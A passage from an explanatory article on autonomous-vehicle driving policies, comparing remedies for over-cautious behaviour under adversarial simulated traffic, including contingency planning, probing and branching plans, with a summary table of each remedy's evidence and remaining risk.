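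The fallback has to remain available after the probe. At 30 metres per second, a car halfway into a lane may not have the time or room to return. Some planners therefore allow only movements from which the car can still reach a known safe state. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews several of these and notes that most contingency planners don't explicitly consider what might be hidden from view. A car could be well prepared for both responses of a visible driver and still pull out in front of a hidden one.

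### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher progress reward | Waiting earns more than going | Arithmetic only | The car accepts too much risk in ordinary traffic |
| Cap on crashes | A crash penalty set too high | Little speed lost in simulated turns | A cap measured in hostile traffic causes waiting |
| Fewer attacks, aimed at crashes | Constant attacks throughout a drive | CARRL: far fewer crashes under attack, 15% slower without | The slower driving itself |
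| Milder, solvable training traffic | Scenes in which nothing works | Faster learning and slightly better progress | Training omits real dangers |
| Limits on others' behaviour | Worst cases that almost never happen | RSS arithmetic; 15 roundabout encounters | Someone exceeds the limits |
| Probing | Hostile and ordinary drivers look alike | Small simulations and model cars | The other driver misreads the move |
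| Branching plans | Committing before seeing the response | 100 simulated merges | No room or time to back off |
| Counting on influence | Assuming that nobody makes room | A user study; simulated merges | A crash when the driver doesn't yield |

The last three remedies come from planners that compare possible movements while driving. A trained policy could learn similar behaviour, but it would need to train in traffic that responds and have some memory of how the other driver has just responded. Replayed vehicles and ADV-0's hostile vehicle don't react to a probe, so a policy trained among them would learn that probing wastes time.

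If the simulated drivers react to the car and only some are hostile, a policy could learn by trial and error to probe whether a driver will yield, because finding the cooperative ones earns it more reward. But the adversary would be learning too, and it could yield to the probe at first, then close the gap once the car had committed. Requiring each simulated driver to behave consistently throughout an encounter would prevent this, but it would also leave the policy unprepared for the rare real driver who changes their mind.
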